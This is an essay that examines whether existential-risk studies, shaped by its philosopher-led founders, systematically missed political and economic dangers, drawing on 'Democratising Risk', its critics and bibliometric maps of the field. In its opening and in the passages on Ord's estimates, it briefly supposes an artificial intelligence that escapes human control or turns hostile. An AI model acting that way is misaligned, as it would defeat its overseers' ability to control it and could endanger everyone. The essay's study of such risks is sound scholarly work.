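# Whether the disciplinary makeup of existential-risk studies gave it systematic forecasting blind spots

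## The field, its founders, and how a blind spot can be tested

Existential-risk studies is a small field that examines what could kill or permanently cripple humanity, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an artificial intelligence that escapes human control. It took shape in the early 2000s, mostly among philosophers and people with a strong interest in future technology, and its researchers have since advised parliaments and the United Nations. Some of the sharpest criticism comes from its own members. In the 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the field's founding outlook, which they called the techno-utopian approach, gave too little weight to politics, institutions and economics. If they are right, the field's forecasts about governments, companies and markets should be worse than its forecasts about technology and disease.

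### What counts as an existential risk

The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers futures in which people survive, such as a permanent world dictatorship or a collapse of civilisation from which nobody could rebuild.

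Bostrom arrived at the category of existential risk by sorting risks according to scope and intensity. Scope is whether a risk threatens one person, a local population or all of humankind. Intensity is whether the harm would be endurable or terminal. A car theft is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

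In that grid, Bostrom classed major worldwide recessions, moderate global warming, a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable risks, because humanity could eventually recover from them. He added that "endurable" did not mean acceptable. Still, all of these events fall outside the subject as the 2002 paper defined it.

The paper does discuss politics. Bostrom lists eleven ways in which intelligent life might end suddenly, ordered roughly and tentatively by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, nuclear war second, natural disease ninth and runaway global warming last. The slower or partial failures include a misguided world government that permanently halts progress and a repressive global regime. Both involve advanced technology. Surveillance or mind control would keep the world government in place, and the repressive regime might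 begin with a small group that controlled the first superintelligence, a machine far beyond human intellect. The paper gives each regime a couple of short paragraphs and does not discuss how a movement wins or loses power.

The wider term "global catastrophic risk" gained currency through a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) write that it commonly means the risk that a significant fraction of all humans will die, or that well-being will fall significantly across the world. Some researchers attach numbers to it. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-risk office, Sundaram and Mani (2025) describe a loss of between 10 and 25 percent of the world's population, and treat existential risks as the extreme cases of global catastrophic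 risk. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would thus be a global catastrophe, but an existential one only if the survivors could never recover.

### The institutes in Oxford and Cambridge

Bostrom was working in Yale's philosophy department when the 2002 paper appeared. Three years later he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from the donor James Martin. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's account of how the institute grew from a three-year project, with only three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years, to about 40 staff just before the COVID-19 pandemic. In its closing statement, the institute gave philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics as examples of its researchers' disciplines. The list includes economics, which complicates the charge of a disciplinary blind spot, but not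 political science, history or sociology. However, the list gives only examples, and from 2017 the institute also housed a programme on AI governance that became its largest team.

According to Sandberg, up to 2016 about 60 percent of the institute's money came through the Oxford school that Martin had endowed, and the rest came in equal parts from the insurer Amlin and from private donors. Open Philanthropy then became the main funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The movement's donors and members have funded and staffed much of the field.

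A sister institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, opened at Cambridge in 2012 according to Sandberg, or in 2011 according to Sundaram and Mani, who work there. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* lists its three founders as the philosopher Huw Price, the software engineer and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the scientist Martin Rees. Reporting on the new centre, the South China Morning Post quoted Rees as saying that the main threats to human existence now came from people and not from nature. That claim concerns human conduct, which none of the three founders studied professionally.

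Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. The philosophy faculty, which housed it, had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute blamed "administrative headwinds". Sandberg also complains about faculty bureaucracy, but concedes that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics" to keep a stable relationship with the faculty. Both accounts come from the institute's side. The dispute is weak evidence of how well the same people forecast wars or pandemics, but it does help explain the field's disciplinary makeup. Sandberg writes that senior appointments of people whose home discipline lay outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange", so at least part of that makeup came from where the field's first institute happened to be housed.

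### Three waves of research

SJ Beard and Emile Torres's history of the field, which now opens Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), begins with a prehistory of novelists and "concerned scientists". Veterans of the atomic bomb project started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and ten years later Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a manifesto that hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The marine biologist Rachel Carson wrote about pesticides, and the astronomer Carl Sagan about nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that would follow if burning cities filled the upper atmosphere with soot. These scientists tended to reason along a single causal chain, from war to firestorm to soot to famine.

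The field proper then developed in three waves. Bostrom's 2002 paper opened the first, which joined transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits, to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. The second came with effective altruism after 2009 and rested on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. The third brought in people from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, who study how failures spread through connected systems and mostly do not share the earlier waves' ethics. One paper from this wave, on classifying global catastrophes, was written by a philosopher of science, an ecologist, a disaster lawyer, a computational geneticist, a conservation biologist and a cosmologist.

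Sundaram and Mani order the history slightly differently, with the concerned scientists as the first wave, Bostrom's philosophical work in the second, and many disciplines again at the end. Their version is easier to remember and fits a question about disciplines. But it leaves out that the donors and stated values changed a good deal between the original's first and second waves, while philosophers stayed in the lead.

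The waves also overlap. When Beard and Torres finished their account in 2020, they thought that a large portion of the field's scholars, perhaps a significant majority, were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. They place themselves in the third wave, and their account is sympathetic to it. That wave has kept growing since. Cremades (2026) described a new horizon scan of the contributors to global catastrophe, an exercise in which experts propose and rank emerging threats. "State capacity deficits", meaning governments too weak to do their job, ranked second of fifteen, behind the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems, and Cremades observed that nearly all fifteen involve institutions. The field in 2026 is rather different from the field in 2008, so a fair test has to judge forecasts from those years separately.

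### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Much of the third wave's disagreement with the earlier waves is about what makes up a risk. Disaster researchers divide risk into four parts, which an earthquake can illustrate.

Suppose equally strong earthquakes strike two cities of the same size. The hazard is the harmful event itself, here the shaking, and it is identical in both. Exposure is who and what is in its way. In the first city few people live on the soft ground near the fault, while in the second a million do, because land there is cheap. Vulnerability is how easily the event hurts those it reaches. The first city has steel-framed buildings and inspectors who enforce the building code, and the second has brick blocks whose builders bribed the inspectors. Response is what people do afterwards, which can help or harm. The first city's government sends rescue teams within the hour,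 while the second's plays down the death toll and turns away foreign aid. The first city might lose a few dozen people and the second tens of thousands.

A seismologist can explain the shaking, but the rest of the difference comes from land prices, corruption, public budgets and the habits of governments, which economists and political scientists study. The four parts of risk therefore matter for the charge against the field. Hazard-centred analysis, which works through a list of hazards (asteroid, virus, rogue AI) and estimates how likely each is to cause human extinction, largely passes over the parts of risk that social scientists know most about. Jehn and colleagues describe the field's early work in roughly these terms, as separate assessments of large, distinct hazards, and report the later criticism that this approach was too simple.

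Three scholars of disaster law, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, applied the division into hazard, exposure and vulnerability to human extinction. In Beard and Torres's explanation of the scheme, a supervolcanic eruption would be the hazard, the worldwide loss of sunlight the exposure, and the failure of global agriculture the vulnerability. Liu, Lauta and Maas also pointed to historical studies in which quite small shocks brought down societies that were already fragile. On that view, there may be no single dramatic hazard to list, and a field that looks for one could miss the danger altogether.

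### What a miss would be

To test the charge, a miss can be defined as an important development that the field's published work left out, rated unlikely or ranked low beforehand. These misses carry different weight. If an event was rated unlikely and then happened, that counts against the forecast, but a subject may have been left out because of a division of labour. Sandberg says that the Oxford institute deliberately left many worthy topics to others. Effective altruists choose their causes partly by how neglected they are, so they may give no attention to a danger that thousands of economists already study, however likely they think it is.

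Giving a low probability to an event that later happens is not necessarily an error. A forecaster who gives ten unrelated events a 10 percent chance each should expect one of them to happen on average, and has about a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one. Critics may then cite that forecast as proof of a blind spot, but judging whether 10 percent was too low requires checking all ten forecasts, including those for events that didn't happen.

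Hindsight also makes it harder to test for blind spots. After a bank fails or a government botches an epidemic, the causes look obvious, and a critic who searches the earlier literature for them will nearly always find that somebody neglected them. Successful warnings are easier to overlook, because one that came true soon sounds like something everyone knew, and one that people heeded may leave no event to count. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told Ronald Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending the spread of nuclear weapons. Nobody can say how much of that was courtesy, but if it was even partly true, Sagan's best forecast was one that did not come true. A test should also count false alarms. *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 bestseller by the biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich, warned of hundreds of millions of deaths from starvation, but famines on that scale did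 not follow.

Another limit is that nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, because no one would be left to do so if it came true. Evidence of blind spots therefore has to come from smaller events and from what researchers wrote about governments and technologies.

### Four explanations and four questions

If the field's forecasts did miss something about politics or economics, the researchers' training is only one possible cause. People notice what they have learned to look for, and a philosopher or a programmer may not think to ask who appoints the health minister. If training is the cause, political scientists and economists who considered the same question at the same time should have done better, including the few who worked inside the field.

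The cause may instead be something the researchers share besides their degrees. Beard and Torres describe a community that is overwhelmingly white, male, able-bodied and English-speaking, and concentrated at a few wealthy universities in the United States, Britain and Scandinavia. They also suggest that some people may keep criticism to themselves for fear of losing funding, though they give no examples. If shared funders, values and places are to blame, political scientists who share them will make the same mistakes as the philosophers, and hiring more political scientists will change little.

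Some omissions may also result from how the field defines existential risk. Bostrom's grid excludes a great depression or a ten-year tyranny, so silence about them was a choice of topic. This is a fair defence of many omissions, but it is weaker when the missed event affects the odds of extinction, as a war between nuclear powers plainly does, or cripples the governments that would have to deal with the next hazard. It is also much weaker for work on global catastrophic risk, which covers less severe events.

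The last explanation is that prediction is hard. Bostrom's 2002 paper includes a catch-all entry, "something unforeseen", under each class of existential disaster. If difficulty explains all of the field's misses, specialists will have missed the same events. Politics may also be harder to forecast than technology for everyone, in which case the field's record would look lopsided even if its members had the ideal mix of degrees. Establishing that training caused a blind spot therefore requires comparing the field's record with other people's.

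Each case raises four questions: what the field's researchers foresaw in writing before the event, what they missed, who made the judgement (including their training and who paid them), and whether specialists in the supposedly missing disciplines did better. Critics and defenders most often skip the last question. The answer should depend on how the specialists did as a group, on the same question and with the same information, because there are thousands of political scientists and economists, and after any upheaval at least one of them will turn out to have predicted it.

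## The 2021 paper "Democratising Risk" and its critics

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp criticised existential-risk studies from inside the field. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They called academic attention to human extinction "commendable and overdue", but thought the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even add to the danger.

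Much of "Democratising Risk" is about ethics and democracy, and it addresses forecasting only indirectly. It argues, roughly, that certain values lead researchers to define risk in a way that makes some dangers look more important than others, and that this process leaves out politics. Two papers from 2018 had already made parts of this argument.

### The forerunners

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, the legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas divided extinction risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and argued that catastrophe could grow out of ordinary social, cultural and natural processes that no one would call existential risks on their own. Nathaniel Cooke, who wrote an introduction to disaster research for effective altruists in 2024, gives two examples from their list of "existential vulnerabilities": the lack of effective governing institutions,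 and the growing similarity of the world's societies and economies. Similarity can be dangerous because a failure that would once have stayed local may reach every country that depends on the same crops, software or banks.

Few people in the field took this up. By May 2021 the paper had 24 citations, while Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk, from 2002 and 2013, had 1,046 between them. Cremer and Kemp, who did the count, call the comparison imperfect, and Bostrom's papers were much older. But Bostrom's papers also averaged far more citations a year, about 39 each against about 8.

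The other forerunner was Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer then working on a doctorate at University College London. In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, Kuhlemann (2018) divided global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. In Cooke's summary, a sexy risk is neat, sudden and technological. It is clear who should study it, as asteroid strikes belong to astronomy and hostile AI to computer science and a few neighbouring subjects. The disaster unfolds within hours to a few years, and advanced technology is its cause, its cure or both, which flatters human ingenuity. An unsexy risk such as climate change belongs to no single discipline, builds up slowly enough for people to get used to it, and comes mostly from human behaviour, so preventing it may take radical social change. In *Sexy vs unsexy catastrophic risks*, a talk at a Cambridge conference, Kuhlemann (2018) added that sexy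 risks get more resources and air time, although some unsexy ones may be far more urgent.

This would explain a preference for neat, technological risks without reference to researchers' degrees. Political scientists have cognitive biases too, and they also need topics that fit a grant committee's categories. Kuhlemann's main example shows how hard it is to interpret neglect. She called overpopulation the most unsexy and pervasive global catastrophic risk, and according to Cooke the vast majority of the field's scholars do not take it seriously. That could be bias, or it could be a reasonable response to the false alarm of *The Population Bomb* and to the fall in birth rates across most of the world since then.

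### From three beliefs to a ranking of risks

Cremer and Kemp begin with the values behind the techno-utopian approach, which they reconstruct as three beliefs. A future with the most advanced possible technology could contain an enormous amount of value, particularly because posthuman beings could live more fulfilling lives than ours. Failing to reach that future would be an existential catastrophe. People therefore have an overwhelming moral duty to prevent that failure, by exceptional measures if necessary. Cremer and Kemp present this as an ideal type, a simplified model that no single thinker has to match in every detail, just as people can speak of capitalism even though every capitalist country is different.

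These beliefs affect what counts as a risk. In 2013 Bostrom tied existential catastrophe to a failure to reach "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. By that definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used more neutral words in his popular book *The Precipice* (2020), defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He thought people could work out what that potential is in a "Long Reflection" after making the world safe. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell which events threaten our potential before deciding what it is.

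The definition also affects how researchers rank dangers, because separating existential risks from lesser catastrophes requires judging which disasters humanity would eventually recover from. Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody knows enough about societies to judge this, when forecasters struggle to predict GDP even a year ahead. They think that in practice a danger gets priority when someone can tell a seemingly complete story of how it kills everyone. AI suits such stories because nobody has built the system in question, so nobody can rule out the ways it might kill. Climate change suits them badly because the story has to fit a great deal of data. A danger can therefore rank higher because there is less evidence about it. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change, while admitting that AI was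 the "most speculative case for a major risk" in his book. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field that looks for the one hazard to kill everybody "will end up writing science fiction".

The warning is only partly convincing. An estimate of the chance of extinction needs some account of how the last people die, so asking for one is not a bias. The remark about science fiction is also less persuasive now. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, in a review of the unstated assumptions behind these AI scenarios, note that concerns once confined to science fiction now shape serious debates. That doesn't make the scenarios true, but it suggests that "speculative" was a poor reason to rank AI low in 2021. "Democratising Risk" is more convincing when it proposes asking instead how much a given process adds to the overall chance of extinction, in the world as it is, and by which plausible routes.

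### Hazards, inevitable technology and tiny probabilities

The same way of thinking produces hazard-centred analysis, which Cremer and Kemp find in most of the field's texts. Ord, for example, concentrates on supervolcanoes. A much smaller eruption could also do worldwide damage if it cut infrastructure that many countries depend on, but anyone who ranks volcanoes only by size will miss it.

Their other example is stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles do not appear to threaten a global catastrophe. But if a nuclear war or solar flare stopped the spraying after the world had relied on it for decades, the warming it had masked would return very quickly, adding to the damage from the war or flare. Someone who assessed each hazard separately would judge the war survivable and the spraying harmless,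 and would overlook the danger of the two combined.

Cremer and Kemp suspect that this neglect of the human side stems from an assumption about technology. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is that people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities unless technological development stops altogether. If an invention is bound to arrive, there is little point in asking who pays for it, who profits from it, or how to limit people's exposure to it. People can then only influence the order in which technologies arrive, which is the aim of differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Ord regards AI as the largest risk of the coming century and accepts that slower development could help, yet *The Precipice* recommends research on safe AI over moratoria or democratic control.

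In a footnote, Cremer and Kemp note that the field's researchers are often quite willing to stop dangerous work in biology, such as gain-of-function experiments, which give viruses new abilities. They suggest that researchers may treat AI differently because the techno-utopian future depends on advanced AI but not on enhanced viruses, rather than because AI is harder to stop. If so, the field's determinism partly reflects what researchers want, even though they present it as a forecast.

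"Democratising Risk" cites a treaty as a counterexample. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention banned the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. The paper also cites the early industrial revolution, when water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. Factory owners switched to steam anyway because they could put the engines in towns full of poor people looking for work. On this account, whether a technology succeeds depends partly on who needs it and who has power.

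Cremer and Kemp use Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) as their example of where determinism can lead. Bostrom imagined that some future invention might devastate civilisation by default, such as a weapon of mass destruction that anyone could make at home. Stability might then require worldwide surveillance, preventive policing and strong global governance. He pictured citizens wearing "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones, which state employees would monitor with help from AI. Cremer and Kemp reply that the people who would run such a system, in armies, powerful states and large technology firms, are often the ones who create the dangerous technology. They cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

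Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, made their most effective attack on this passage. One correctly pointed out that Bostrom presented the idea as a hypothesis, said he was unsure whether it was true, and warned in the same paper that surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might hold power permanently. Cremer answered that Bostrom had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and had promoted the idea to a wide public. Another reader observed that a few sentences about possible abuse, with no history of actual surveillance states, were a thin treatment for a policy article. Bostrom had foreseen the political danger but left it largely unexamined, much as he had passed quickly over repressive world regimes in his 2002 paper.

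The last step in the paper's argument is about expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. According to one low estimate, ten quadrillion people could still be born if humanity never leaves Earth. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in a hundred million, would then be worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom's figures for a future in space are vastly larger, so by his calculation even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion people today.

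The multiplication is correct, but nobody can measure a change of one in a hundred million in the probability of extinction. If the action were just as likely to raise the risk by that amount, its expected benefit would be zero. Cremer and Kemp conclude that such calculations can make personal guesses look objective. They also cite Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. Even a tiny chance that the stranger is telling the truth makes handing over the wallet look like the better bet. Forum commenters replied that Bostrom and other philosophers close to the field had done much of the work on this puzzle, and that the obvious fix, ignoring very small probabilities, might also rule out voting. That is a fair defence of the philosophers, but it doesn't help anyone check a forecast, because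 no record could show whether a probability that small was right.

### What the paper says about training

Very little of the argument in "Democratising Risk" depends on researchers' academic disciplines. The field's professional makeup comes up near the end, in a list of similarities among its members that also includes income, class, ideology, age and religion. Cremer and Kemp write that the field is "at the highest levels dominated by analytic moral philosophers", but they give no count and cite no source for this. The version in Beard and Hobson's anthology (Cremer and Kemp 2024) repeats the remark unchanged.

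"Democratising Risk" mainly recommends that researchers separate the science of extinction from its ethics, state their assumptions openly, learn from climate science and disaster research, and submit policy proposals to citizens' assemblies. It also predicts that a more varied field would forecast more accurately, relying partly on a theoretical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page about diverse groups of problem-solvers. But it doesn't check how predictions the field's researchers made in, say, 2008 turned out, or compare those researchers with political scientists or economists who considered the same questions.

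The argument could therefore be right about method without showing that disciplinary training matters, since an economist can hold the three beliefs and a philosopher can reject them. The four forerunners are slight evidence that training does matter, since all were legal scholars or lawyers and noticed things the founders had overlooked. But the sample is small, and later critics singled out these four because they agreed with them.

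### Twenty-eight drafts

The paper's reception also caused a dispute. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) reported that the published text was version 28 and that more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because she and Kemp expected them to be sceptical. She wrote that many reviewers were helpful, but that others accused the pair of bad intentions and some, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication. These scholars said privately that criticism of effective altruism's central figures could cost people funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said she and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified, and called for changes in how the movement governed itself and distributed its money.

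In the comments, the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, wrote that it pained him to hear of the pressure, and offered to fund or otherwise support in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. A commenter speaking for Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger "didn't speak for" the foundation. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grant-maker, also expressed interest in paying for critiques.

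These replies are good evidence that the funders did not want to punish the authors. They are weaker evidence that nobody was censoring themselves, because a researcher who expects punishment will keep quiet even if the expectation is wrong. According to Cremer, several people had privately thanked the authors for saying what they themselves would not dare to write. Beard and Torres had suggested in their history of the field that fear for funding might silence critics, but they gave no examples. Cremer's account is at least an improvement on that, although the people in it remain anonymous.

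It later emerged that Émile Torres, by then a fierce public opponent of longtermism, had worked with Kemp on an early draft. One commenter called it deceptive to leave this out and asked whether it might explain some of the hostility. Cremer answered that she had joined in December 2020, that the authors had parted ways with Torres and rewritten the paper, and that the reviewers she described had not known about the earlier collaboration. If the reviewers did not know, Torres's reputation cannot explain their reactions, but only the people involved could confirm that.

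### The replies on substance

Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or did not dominate the field. The objection has some merit. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024) reprints a 2018 paper that sorts catastrophes by the critical system they threaten, the way they spread around the world, and the failure to prevent them. Its six authors came from six different fields, and it has provided a framework for much of the Cambridge centre's research. One of the field's two best-known institutes was therefore already using a different approach when the critique appeared. Cremer and Kemp knew the 2018 paper but thought such alternatives were cited and used far less. They are probably right about the books the public reads but wrong if they mean everything the field produces, so a mistaken forecast should count against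 the people who made it, not the whole field.

In a related reply, a forum commenter argued that quite different values lead to similar priorities. A person might have no interest in posthumans, want eight billion ordinary people to go on living happily on Earth for another 100,000 years, and value each future life at only 1 percent of a present one. If people live for 80 years, that future holds about ten trillion of them. At 1 percent each, they count as much as 100 billion people alive today, over twelve times the present population, so this person would also put a high priority on preventing extinction. The argument weakens the claim that techno-utopian values drive the field's choice of subject, but it does not address the complaints about method.

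The best evidence that the founding texts did not forget politics is Ord's treatment of risk factors. *The Precipice* borrows the idea from public health, where smoking counts as a risk factor because it makes several fatal diseases more likely. An existential risk factor, similarly, raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without necessarily being one itself. Ord's measure of a factor's contribution can be written as a subtraction:

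contribution of a factor = P(catastrophe, with the factor at its present level) − P(catastrophe, with the factor at its lowest achievable level)

Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He put the total chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, or nearly 17 percent. If that chance would be 15 percent in a world where everyone knew the great powers would not fight, the factor contributes nearly two percentage points. Ord guessed that it contributes more than one point. That is over ten times the direct risk he assigned to nuclear war, because the threat of war would also encourage reckless AI development and work on biological weapons. It is also far more than he assigned to all natural hazards combined.

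So a central text of the supposedly techno-centric approach ranks an international political problem above most of the technical ones. Cremer and Kemp were aware of this. They describe Ord's framework as a more moderate version of Bostrom's, and object that the line between a direct risk and an indirect factor is a guess, as the long and varied stories about AI show. Their objection seems right, but it doesn't show that Ord overlooked politics. The more serious weakness is that the estimate for great-power war is one philosopher's judgement, made without a model of how likely such wars are or what causes them, on a question that international relations scholars specialise in.

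The dispute over technological determinism centres on competition between states. A forum commenter doubted that the United States, China and Russia would all give up a technology with large military and economic advantages unless some form of global governance forced them to, and noted that "Democratising Risk" expressed suspicion of global governance too. On this view, the apparent determinism is pessimism about politics. The most careful statement of this position in the field's literature came from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that military and economic competition selects for technologies that bring strategic advantage. Anyone who blames determinism on the founders' ignorance of politics has to explain why a specialist in politics arrived at a version of it.

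The weather treaty is a weak answer to Dafoe's argument. Making it rain on a supply road was never a decisive weapon, so states gave up little. The treaty also covers only hostile use, and China runs a large cloud-seeding programme. Technologies that states limited despite a real advantage would be better examples. The convention on biological weapons comes closest, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Still, slowing a technology by a decade may be possible where stopping it forever is not, and much of the field's early writing paid little attention to that middle option. Cooke wrote in 2024 that effective altruists had begun only in the previous year or two to treat advanced AI as something that people could slow or even stop. Their training can hardly have changed much in that time, which suggests that the earlier fatalism had more to do with what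 they believed than with how they were trained.

Other readers objected to the paper's standard of argument. One of the most upvoted comments complained that the paper often asserted its case instead of arguing it, and that it left out even the obvious arguments for differential technological development. Cremer replied that the paper should be read as a research agenda that lists open questions, not as a refutation, and that answering every counterargument would have made it far longer. That defence is reasonable, but it means critics of the field can't use the paper as proof that the field's methods produced bad forecasts.

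### Later restatements

Later critics focused more on disciplines. In January 2023, two months after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, a group of effective altruists anonymously published *Doing EA Better* on the same forum. They complained that the movement ignored entire disciplines with relevant knowledge and mistook seniority and shared values for expertise.

Cooke named the missing disciplines: disaster risk reduction, safety science, risk analysis, futures studies, and the study of science and technology in society. The list does not include economics or political science. Cooke admits that an absence is hard to cite, and points to a forthcoming survey by Ximena Barker Huesca, which finds that key texts by MacAskill, Bostrom and Ord contain little about any part of risk except hazards. The survey is closer to an audit, although it covers what the texts discuss and not whether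 their predictions came true.

Cooke also reports that Beard and colleagues assessed the methods researchers have used to estimate existential risk, and found that the least rigorous were the most popular and the most often cited. The best-known numbers, such as Ord's one in six and Martin Rees's one in two for the survival of civilisation, are individual judgements with little or no method behind them. The missing disciplines do not yet offer a proven replacement. Many of their tools, such as scenario planning, deliberately avoid firm predictions, and Cooke concedes that this makes it hard to tell the good tools from the bad.

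## Who writes about existential risk

Cremer and Kemp's remark about moral philosophers needs a count to support it, as does the broader criticism that philosophers, mathematicians and technologists lead the field while political scientists and economists are scarce. Nobody seems to have published a tally of researchers' degrees, so the evidence must come from counts of papers, lists of authors and surveys of effective altruists.

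### A map of the literature

Jehn and colleagues made the most thorough count of papers. Their team of nine included Kemp and Sundaram, so it was unlikely to be hostile to the critics. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,437. Many were not about the end of humanity, because authors also write about existential risks to a single patient or industry.

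The team sorted the documents by comparing their reference lists. Two documents count as similar if they cite the same works, and a shared reference counts for less when many other documents cite it too. If two papers cite an obscure article that nothing else in the collection cites, that adds one half to the strength of the link between them. If both cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, and 400 documents in the collection do so, that adds only one four-hundredth. Software then grouped closely linked documents into clusters. The team dropped documents with very weak links or none and voted to remove clusters about unrelated subjects, which left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

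One cluster contains the field's foundational texts. The others cover AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food supplies after a catastrophe, risk management, reasoning about risk, and new biotechnology. AI is the largest topic, with about a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change is a close second. The literature grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It shrank briefly in 2020, when only the pandemics cluster grew, presumably because researchers had turned to COVID-19.

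The governance cluster was one of the two largest between 2000 and 2010, and its share has fallen steadily since. This is weak evidence for the critics, because when the field produced ten or fewer papers a year, two or three could make a cluster look dominant. The cluster also doesn't contain all the field's work on politics. Most of the pandemics cluster, for example, is about how governments and the public handle epidemics. A political scientist who writes about vaccines will cite other papers on vaccines, so the software will put the work in that cluster. The governance cluster's own most common subject is solar geoengineering, which includes stratospheric aerosol injection, and only a few of its papers deal with how the world might govern catastrophic risks in general.

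The absence of a nuclear-war cluster is more telling. Scholars have studied nuclear war since 1945, and it accounts for 69 percent of mentions of existential hazards in the UN's digital library, according to a count that Jehn and colleagues cite. But most nuclear scholars don't use the field's vocabulary, and they cite few of the same sources. The team also found no document that explicitly examined conflict between great powers as a global catastrophic risk, although it was Ord's main example of a risk factor. The people who use the field's vocabulary apparently left the subject to others, such as political scientists, who have written about it for decades. That may be a sensible division of labour, but it works only if the field reads their work, and the small overlap in sources suggests that it mostly didn't.

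Authors in the United States and Britain wrote about 60 percent of the publications. About 75 percent of the authors were men, according to software that guesses gender from first names, and so were all ten of the most prolific. Shared places and backgrounds may explain the field's mistakes better than degrees do, but these figures don't separate the two explanations.

### What counting papers leaves out

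A map based on topics and references cannot show what discipline anyone trained in, because a philosopher and an epidemiologist who both write about pandemics will appear in the same cluster.

The search also missed a good deal of relevant work. Jehn co-wrote a paper on growing seaweed as food after a nuclear war, but it contains neither search phrase, so it isn't in the data. The data also leave out posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Much of the technical research on AI safety appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and an earlier study found that only a small fraction of it reached academic outlets. The count therefore probably understates the share of programmers and other technologists.

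Roughly half the documents had no link to the main group, usually because their reference lists overlapped too little with the rest or because OpenAlex recorded them incorrectly. The team checked these documents by hand and found many books and a large group of critiques, including "Democratising Risk". A map of shared references is therefore least reliable for the field's critics and outsiders, the people whose absence Cremer and Kemp complained about.

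Sundaram and Mani come closer to a breakdown by discipline. In an appendix to their review for the UN, they report finding 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk" in Scopus, a commercial database of academic publications. In both cases most of the documents came from the social sciences, which, taken at face value, refutes the premise.

However, Scopus assigns subjects to journals, not to authors. *Futures*, which Scopus lists under social sciences, is among the journals that publish the most on these risks, chiefly papers from the foundations cluster. If it published a philosopher's essay on the definition of existential risk, the essay would count as social science. Sundaram and Mani warn that the search for "existential risk" also picks up unrelated papers. That problem hardly affects the search for "global catastrophic risk", a term almost nobody uses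 in another sense, and that search gave the same result. So the field does publish largely in social-science journals, where social scientists can read and referee its work, but the figures do not show that social scientists wrote the papers.

### The most published and the most cited

Lists of authors allow a more direct check, because researchers' training is usually public. Jehn compiled one from a database that the Cambridge centre runs, in which volunteers tag papers as relevant to existential risk, and posted it as *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles* (FJehn, 2023). Seth Baum came first and David Denkenberger second, and both were at the top again in the 2025 review.

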